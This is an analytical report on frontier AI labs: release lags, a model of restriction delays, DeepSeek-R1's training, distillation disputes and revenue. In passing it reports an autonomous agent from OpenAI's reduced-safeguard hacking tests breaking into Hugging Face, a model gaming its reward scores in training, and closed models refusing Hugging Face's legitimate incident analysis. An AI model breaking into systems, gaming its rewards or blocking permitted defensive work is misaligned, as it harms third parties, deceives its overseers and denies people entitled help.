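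Other laboratories have since released models in stages too, but much faster. OpenAI spent weeks previewing GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics and explaining why its cybersecurity skills needed stronger safeguards, according to *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*. OpenAI then gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised that all paying users would have it within days. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October.

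### Leads that outsiders can't see

A developer always has its model for some time before customers do. This does not by itself distort the comparison between two laboratories, because both of them wait. The distortion comes from the difference between the waits:

public lead = internal lead + follower's wait − leader's wait

Suppose one laboratory finishes a model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April, but both release their models on 1 May. The public lead is zero, although the first laboratory was three months ahead. Public data understate a lead when the leader waits longer than the follower to release a model, and overstate it when the follower waits longer.

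The leader may wait longer before releasing a model, because no competing product forces it to hurry and its model is the first to have whatever new dangers come with the extra ability. Mythos Preview fits this pattern. If Anthropic's employees were using the same model from 24 February, 105 days passed before the public could use one of its class. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went on sale 47 days before Fable 5. On the cybersecurity index, OpenAI therefore had the best publicly available model in late April and May, while Anthropic had a stronger one and was already sharing it with selected organisations.

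Little is known about how long other models go unreleased after training. Companies announce when partners and customers get access, but seldom say when they finished training or when their staff began to use the model. The measured lag also depends on which announced date is used. Gemini 4 Argon reached Claude Fable 5.1's score 42 days after Fable 5.1's release, counting to Argon's public launch, or 29 days after, counting to the date Google's partners got access.

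Some internal models are never sold under their own names, and outsiders may learn of them only by accident. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its internal tests of hacking ability, which it had run with reduced safeguards. OpenAI identified an internal-only research model, IM1, as the main driver. IM1 has no public ECI score, so no published comparison of OpenAI with its rivals that summer included it.

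An internal lead can matter even if it disappears before the public release, because the laboratory can use the better model in its own research in the meantime.

### Who a restriction delays

The lags measured so far are the times between one model's release and another's. Commey argues that they don't show how long a restriction delays access, because some people have more ways around it than others. A government's hackers might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. A volunteer who maintains free software probably can't do any of this and has to wait for a public release. Restricting a model could therefore delay the volunteer more than the hackers.

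The paper turns this into a model with a waiting time for each group. T is the time until the group has an adequate substitute for the restricted AI model, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which substitutes arrive:

probability of having a substitute by time t = 1 − e^(−λt)

The average wait for a substitute is 1/λ. If a group has several independent routes to one, their rates add, so two routes that would each take two years on average give an average wait of one year. In the paper's main example, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year, or an average wait of about 13 months, and defenders have a rate of 0.70, or about 17 months. After one year of restriction, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders 50%. An immediate release would have raised both to 100%, a larger gain for the defenders. When the restricted model is equally useful to both groups,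 immediate release helps defenders more whenever the attackers' rate is higher.

Commey stresses that this is not an argument for releasing everything. Opportunistic attackers, unlike sophisticated ones, have no other route to the capability and will use whatever is freely available, so a restriction delays them for as long as it lasts. A developer also cannot take back weights that people have already copied.

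A programme like Glasswing has to pass a stricter test. The selected defenders gain a real head start only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ (mu), attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the window lasts for a time τ (tau), the probability is:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the paper's main example, μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders need about five months on average. With those values and the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, P is about 33%. A window of a full year would raise it to 70%. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers are fast (λ = 4), however, P is only 11% after a year, and a longer window would raise it by less than a percentage point.

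None of these rates was measured, so 33% is not an estimate of Glasswing's success. Fable 5's safeguards may also have kept part of the window open after June. The model is useful for identifying what would have to be measured, above all how fast the chosen organisations repaired their software. Commey also ran the model with 2,048 different sets of assumptions. Releasing open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a period of early access for defenders in 31% and permanent restriction in 18%. These shares are weak evidence about the real world, because the figure for permanent restriction ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely the assumptions could vary.

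A model's release date also doesn't always show when people can use it. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small hospital may be unable to run the model even if it can download the files on the same day as a large company.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, restrictions on closed AI models delayed the company's defenders. Its security team wanted AI models to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first tried leading closed models through their APIs, but they rejected the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines.

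## DeepSeek-R1 and how followers catch up

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024 and kept the training method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, and a paper on how it had trained the model. Because of that paper, outsiders know far more about how DeepSeek caught up than about how most other followers did.

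### What R1 matched and what it didn't

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) compared R1 with the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released on 17 December 2024, and with V3, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model from the same month.

| Test | DeepSeek V3 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
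| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in contest mathematics and programming. It was behind in science and code editing, and far behind on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts rather than reasoning. Because o1 was hard to use from mainland China, DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so differences of a point or two mean little.

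The lag therefore depends on the subject. In contest mathematics, R1 matched a model released 34 days earlier. On the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, it matched o1-preview and o1-mini, released 130 days earlier. Cloutier and colleagues found a longer lag. On their reasoning tests, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1-preview, the first closed reasoning model. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

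All these figures leave out o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, a month before R1, but didn't release until April 2025. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147 and o1 at about 143. R1 was above 135 and below o1, so it was between four and twelve points behind o3, or roughly four to ten months at 14 points a year. This estimate assumes that o3 was already as good in December as the version released in April. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts R1 about eight months behind at its release, though closer in some skills.

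### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, which it had trained to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. V3-Base has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, which makes it cheaper to run. Before further training, it scored 15.6% on AIME.

The researchers first trained a model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, so it improved by trial and error without seeing any human solutions. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic. A program then set the reward for each answer by comparing a mathematics result with the known solution, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. It also checked that the model had kept its reasoning separate from its final answer.

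The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all 16 answers have the right format, and 4 are correct and earn one point more than the other 12, then each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Two other parts of the formula keep each adjustment small. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of about the same size to judge how well an answer is going. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

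If all 16 answers are wrong, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question, so the recipe works only with a base model that already solves hard problems sometimes. Guo and colleagues think V3-Base could do this because its training text contained so much mathematics and code. A developer without a strong base model could not have reproduced R1 by following the paper.

After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME. Nobody had shown it how to reason, but its answers had grown much longer and it had begun to check its own work. Late in training, the word "wait" suddenly became common as the model broke off to reconsider a step in its reasoning.

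R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at other kinds of work. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four steps:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples.
2. It ran reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
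3. It had the resulting model answer many questions several times and kept only correct, readable answers. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, this time on everyday requests as well as on reasoning. No program can check whether a letter is well written, so other AI models scored these answers for helpfulness and safety.

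DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety scores only in the last 400 of the final 1,700 training steps. When trained on these scores for longer, the model learned to raise them without giving better answers.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Aider-Polyglot | ArenaHard (quality of everyday answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 12.2 | 53.6 |
| R1 after step 1 | 59.0 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 after step 2 | 74.0 | 25.6 | 73.2 |
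| R1 after step 3 | 78.1 | 44.8 | 75.6 |
| R1 after step 4 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero was already almost as good at mathematics as the finished model. The later steps mostly made R1 a better assistant and a better programmer.

### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek reports that this training cost $294,000. It used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1. Including the work of preparing examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek calculated the cost assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

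The figure leaves out the cost of training V3-Base, which was about six million dollars, or twenty times as much. It also leaves out salaries and DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model with other chips. Many people took the six million dollars to be the full cost of a frontier model, which contributed to a fall in technology shares. thezvi objects that they were comparing the computing bill for one model with the entire budgets of American laboratories. In a fair comparison, DeepSeek still spent less, but the difference was much smaller.

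*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that training R1, including its base model, took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Its figure for o1 is ten times as high, but is a guess because OpenAI has published so little about it.

### Knowing that it can be done

Epoch AI asks whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up for the shortage by using what it has more efficiently. The leaders can use most of the same methods. If a new method halves the computing power everyone needs, the leaders still have ten times as much as the follower, so a method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more.

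Followers have an advantage in knowing what to attempt. Until OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, other laboratories could not be sure that a large investment in reasoning would pay off. Several released reasoning models within months of o1, some of which had needed several times less computing power. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. DeepSeek also had a head start because its researchers had published GRPO in early 2024.

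A similar thing happened in biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, working from little more than a rough description. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much computing power as DeepMind.

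Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. A follower that learned the whole method on release day would still have to train a model, which might take three months, while the leader kept working. The leader can also copy from its followers, and DeepSeek's paper and weights were as useful to OpenAI as to any follower.

Cloutier and colleagues are more impressed by the speed of imitation. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to match each era's first important closed model roughly halved from one era to the next. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open model took six months to pass it. Measured against GPT-5.2, the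 time fell by less than a third. Three eras are also very little evidence for a trend.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor whose terms of use forbid it.

DeepSeek's paper also contains one of the clearest public demonstrations of how well distillation works. The researchers fine-tuned several of Alibaba's small Qwen models on the 800,000 examples they had collected for R1.

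| Model | Weights used per token | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

On AIME, even the smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. The training examples totaled about four billion tokens, less than 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3-Base. Epoch AI describes DeepSeek's method as the stricter form of distillation, in which the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. API customers can't normally get all those probabilities. But the paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, so the result is relevant to what a competitor could do with text from an API.

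Results on contest mathematics overstate the benefits of distillation. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the computing power the Qwen students needed by a factor of several hundred or more on some mathematics problems, but only by a factor of several on GPQA. It found little broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, Ai2, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten.

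#### The accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025, days after R1 came out, that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of training V3-Base. They acknowledge that the web pages they collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. Anyone who trains on the recent web has this problem, so the fact that a model writes like ChatGPT is weak evidence that its developer deliberately trained it on OpenAI's outputs.

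Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, who replaced each blocked account with a new one. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would help with a step like the first one in R1's training. Others had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

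The number of exchanges differed greatly between the companies. The last column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |

On that assumption, MiniMax collected about thirty times as much text as DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into Qwen, while DeepSeek collected less than half the amount needed for that distillation. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

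Anthropic concludes that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. The counts don't establish that, because they measure what the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with all three companies and supports export controls on chips. It argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. It linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment details and other records that outsiders can't check, although it says other companies saw the same behaviour on their platforms.

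#### How much it helps

Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, accepts that Chinese laboratories distil American models but thinks the benefit is shrinking. In Lambert's account, a follower uses the teacher's answers mainly at an early stage, to show its model what good reasoning in a new subject looks like, which takes around a million questions with good answers. A long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follows, and this later work now contributes more to final performance than it did in R1's time. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of fully open models have struggled to improve their students by switching to stronger teachers.

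Lambert builds open models, so he has an interest opposite to Anthropic's. But the argument fits R1's results. R1 scored 59.0% on AIME after the first step of its training, which used a few thousand examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%. R1-Zero had reached 77.9% without any such examples.

Two estimates for Kimi K3 give a very rough idea of how many months distillation saves. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged K3's basic training to be about eight months behind, partly from how well it does mathematics without writing out any steps. thezvi himself estimates that the finished model is six months behind. If both are right, Moonshot made up about two months in the later stages of training, where distillation takes place. Some of that gain would have come from Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, so distillation from American models would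 have saved less than two months. Either estimate could easily be off by two months.

### Staff, cheaper training and failed experiments

Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, and some have gone from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Epoch AI doubts that followers gain from this on balance, because people also move to the leaders, who pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. These moves may therefore help the leaders more than the followers, though Epoch AI doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

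Training methods also improve, so a follower can reach an old level of ability with less computing power than the leader needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates somewhat faster improvement than earlier studies did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3's new design and training data made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which was a year older. At that rate, a follower six months behind needs about 1.6 times less computing power than the leader did, which helps but is far short of a tenfold reduction.

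A follower can also skip some of the leader's failed experiments. This could matter a great deal, because leading laboratories use most of their computing power on experiments rather than final training runs. R1-Zero, which took 69% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported, showed that reinforcement learning can work without human examples, and anyone who has read the paper doesn't need to find that out again. Followers still have to do a lot of their own testing, however. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training.

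A shortage of computing power may also push a laboratory to look for unusual ways to save it. GRPO is an example, as is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. Leaders risk more money when they try something new on a huge training run. Still, the largest advances, including reasoning and the basic design of today's language models, came from OpenAI and Google.

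### What slows followers down

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent more than Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and has it quadrupling each year while OpenAI's triples.

A rough calculation makes it plausible that followers with a tenth of the leader's computing power are only months behind. Suppose the leader's computing power grows fourfold each year and its methods become 2.5 times as efficient. Its effective computing power then grows tenfold a year, so a follower with a tenth as much is one year behind. If distillation reduces what the follower needs by a factor of three, the lag falls to a little over six months, or about seven with OpenAI's slower growth. Spending is a crude measure of the computing power used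 in training, and the factor of three is only one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold". Still, the result is close to many of the measured lags.

On this reasoning, the lag stays the same as long as the follower's budget grows at the same rate as the leader's, however large the difference in dollars becomes. Epoch AI suspects this has been the case so far. It thinks the gap in computing power could widen over the next two or three years, because American companies are building huge data centres while export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI names as chief executive of Z.ai, has said the gap between the two countries may actually be widening. Chinese companies can reduce the shortage by renting chips abroad or smuggling them, and later perhaps by using better Chinese chips.

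A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a follower can serve. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions after it introduced Kimi K3, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

Private data matters most for work that a program can't easily check. For everyday conversation, DeepSeek used little human feedback. It used 66,000 pairs of answers to train the model that judged helpfulness, and had V3 choose the better answer in each pair. Software engineering was harder because each attempt took so long to test. DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning there, and R1 scored only seven points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. By then Anthropic was turning Claude into a product for programmers, and could learn from how they used it which tasks mattered and where the model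 failed. Lambert says the hardest part of distillation is now getting good tasks, which a laboratory with many customers sees every day.

Secrecy still slows followers, but less than it did in 2024. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so users could copy its answers but not the steps that led to them. Lambert says that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on, but that followers have found ways to get the reasoning out of closed models. Anthropic's account of the prompts that DeepSeek and Moonshot sent to Claude supports his second point.

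Developers can also withhold the model itself. Only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview in the nine weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so nobody else could distil it. Governments can restrict access too, and S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the American government had temporarily put export controls on Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Such limits work only until the public release. MiniMax's 24-hour switch suggests how quickly copying can begin after that.

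### Where Kimi K3 came from

Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced on 16 July 2026, owes much of its ability to its size. Most open-weight models had stayed at around one trillion weights while their developers focused on reinforcement learning, but K3 has 2.8 trillion. Most of these weights are divided into 896 groups, known as experts, and the model uses only 16 experts for each token, so it costs much less to run than its size suggests. thezvi thinks K3's benchmark results overstate its ability, and that it may be about as good as one would expect of a Kimi model that large. An unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put it exactly on the trend for Chinese models, so there is no sudden jump that needs a special explanation.

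K3's training resembles R1's on a much larger scale. According to the anonymous *Kimi K3 — Research Notes*, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples, used reinforcement learning to make nine specialised versions, and then trained a single model to learn from all of them. The last step is also distillation, but from Moonshot's own models. R1-Zero had practised on questions whose answers a program could check. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, describes K3 practising on tasks inside 51 million isolated virtual computers.

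Published methods also helped. K3 uses a variant of multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that DeepSeek made public in 2024. Other developers can in turn build on K3, because Moonshot published the model's weights, a 47-page technical report and three of its own training tools on 27 July, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

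How much K3 owes to American models is in dispute. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale and switching between methods of access to avoid detection. Quartz (2026) reports that he also accused it of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reported that the Commerce Department was already formally investigating whether Chinese companies had access to such chips. The White House did not object to all distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that officials reserved the word "theft" for large campaigns that relied on fake accounts, evasion or breaches of a company's terms.

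China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said there was no evidence for them and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short time between American and Chinese releases. What American companies do is irrelevant to what Moonshot did, but the timing is a better argument, at least for Fable 5.

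Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot introduced K3. Lambert thinks this was probably too late to affect K3, because a teacher model's answers are most useful early in development, which takes much longer than 37 days. thezvi believes that Moonshot did distil Claude, probably Fable 5 above all, but that this is far from the whole explanation for K3. Older Claude models are more likely teachers. By February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting millions of their answers, so Moonshot would have had months to use them. The subjects Anthropic listed, including coding, tool use and computer vision, are also among K3's strengths.

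The Decoder sees K3's uneven abilities, especially its weakness in cybersecurity, as another sign of distillation. Claude's safety filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of them and could be good at programming but poor at hacking. The British and American institutes tested the closed models with such filters off, which would make K3's gap in cybersecurity look larger.

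The explanation is reasonable, but some evidence doesn't fit it well. Fable 5 also refused most requests in GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's computational biology test, yet thezvi reports that K3 did better there than expected. If K3 were weak wherever Claude refuses to answer, it should have done badly in biology too, unless Moonshot had another teacher for that subject. K3 also beat Fable 5 on some of the tests that Moonshot published, which a model that only imitated its teacher would be unlikely to do. On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35.

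K3 may be weak in cybersecurity simply because, like other open-weight models, it struggles with long attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released less than four months after K3, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three of the British institute's simulated networks. If Claude's filters worked as intended, Moonshot must have developed most of that skill without Claude.

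## What the lead has earned in revenue, prices and market share

The leading AI companies have earned a great deal of money, but their earnings have not simply followed the highest test scores. OpenAI had the top public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index for most of the period from March 2023 to June 2026, but Anthropic overtook it among American business customers in April 2026, while OpenAI was first on the index.

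### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic was tiny in the GPT-4 era. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion at the end of that year, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Later figures come from Anthropic's filings to sell shares to the public, most recently *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results to June, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers July to September.

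| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $1.2 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| October to December 2025 | about $2 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |

The figure for late 2025 is a rough calculation. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue from large customers at $26.1 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, or 74% of its total revenue. That makes the total about $35.3 billion. Anthropic earned $33.3 billion of that in 2026, which leaves about $2 billion for the last three months of 2025.

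The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue that year at $13.07 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's. In August 2026, Lipschultz and Metz's *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion. Anthropic had probably moved ahead, since its annualized revenue was $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third.

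The comparison is imperfect because the companies count revenue differently, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment, including the cloud company's share. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes this way. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of each payment (an invented figure), Anthropic's revenue would be a tenth lower, or about $61 billion a year. That is still well above OpenAI's $40 billion, though OpenAI's revenue had presumably grown by the end of September too.

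Profits have been much weaker than revenue. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, when it was usually first on the index. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The company also had $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity.

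### Do business customers follow the best model?

The best public record of AI companies' business customers comes from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices. Its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and each month counts a business as a customer of any AI company it paid (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026).

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
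|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The adoption figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* and Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The levels may not be strictly comparable over time, so the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is safer to use. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) gives 41% and 39% for May, which would mean that both companies gained almost seven points in one month. That looks more like a change in Ramp's method than a sudden rise in customers. OpenAI was first on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025 and April 2026, and again by 23 October 2026.

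Anthropic gained customers mainly by being good at programming. In Kharazian's data, engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Anthropic put its programming agent, Claude Code, on general release in May 2025, and Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the company has added more than $65 billion to its run rate since then. Although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had higher test scores than Claude Opus 4.5, they found it less pleasant to use because OpenAI's programming product was cruder. Anthropic therefore led in the work that customers paid most for, while ranking second on a general index.

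Something similar had happened a year earlier on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to almost any model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue there in early 2025 (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*), although OpenAI's reasoning models had led the index since September 2024.

Anthropic gained little in the summer of 2026 from taking first place on the index with Claude Fable 5. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes the model's adoption as mediocre and reports that customers were turning to cheaper models. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was recovering. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

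In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models worked less well in practice. Mowshowitz writes that users disliked three successive Opus models, that Fable 5 had problems with data retention, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra can explain little of the slowdown, since it came out no earlier than the last month of the quarter. The other complaints fit the Ramp data, in which customers respond to how useful a model is in their own work.

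Astra's lead also had little effect at first. In October, businesses in Ramp's sample spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens than in September and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points that month, while the share paying OpenAI stayed flat.

Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) reported in February that 79% of OpenAI's customers in the Ramp data also paid Anthropic. These companies can move work from one model to the other without cancelling anything, so spending shows the switching better than a count of paying customers. In a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited in the same article, OpenAI's share of companies' spending on APIs fell from 50% to 27% while Anthropic's rose from 24% to 40%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but the direction of the change is consistent with Anthropic's audited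 revenue.

### Open-weight use and the price of equal ability

The use of open-weight models has grown even faster than that of closed ones. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives estimates for OpenRouter:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillion tokens) | Share of the four |
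|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four American companies processed nearly 40 times as many tokens in July 2026 as they had 18 months earlier. Over the same period, the number processed by everyone else, mostly developers of open-weight models, grew more than 200-fold. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight by August, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

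In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 79% use open models and 71% use closed ones, so half use both. Developers who use open models are 12 percentage points less likely to have put them into a finished product than those who use closed models.

Token counts are a poor measure of revenue, because a token from a closed model usually costs far more than one from an open model. Taboga cites average prices on OpenRouter in mid-2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight to one. If that ratio still held in July 2026, and all other models cost as much as the open ones, the four American companies would have received about 70% of the revenue from 23% of the tokens.

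Part of that price difference reflects better models. Comparing two models with nearly equal scores, such as Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 in July 2026, helps show what buyers pay for a closed model of the same ability. Artificial Analysis paid for every token when it ran its Intelligence Index on them, so its bill also shows the cost of completing the work.

| Model | Weights | Index score | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cost of running the index |
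|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 51 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Kimi K3 | open from late July | 57 | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | about the same as Kimi K3 | $5 / $25 | $3,753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 60 | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |

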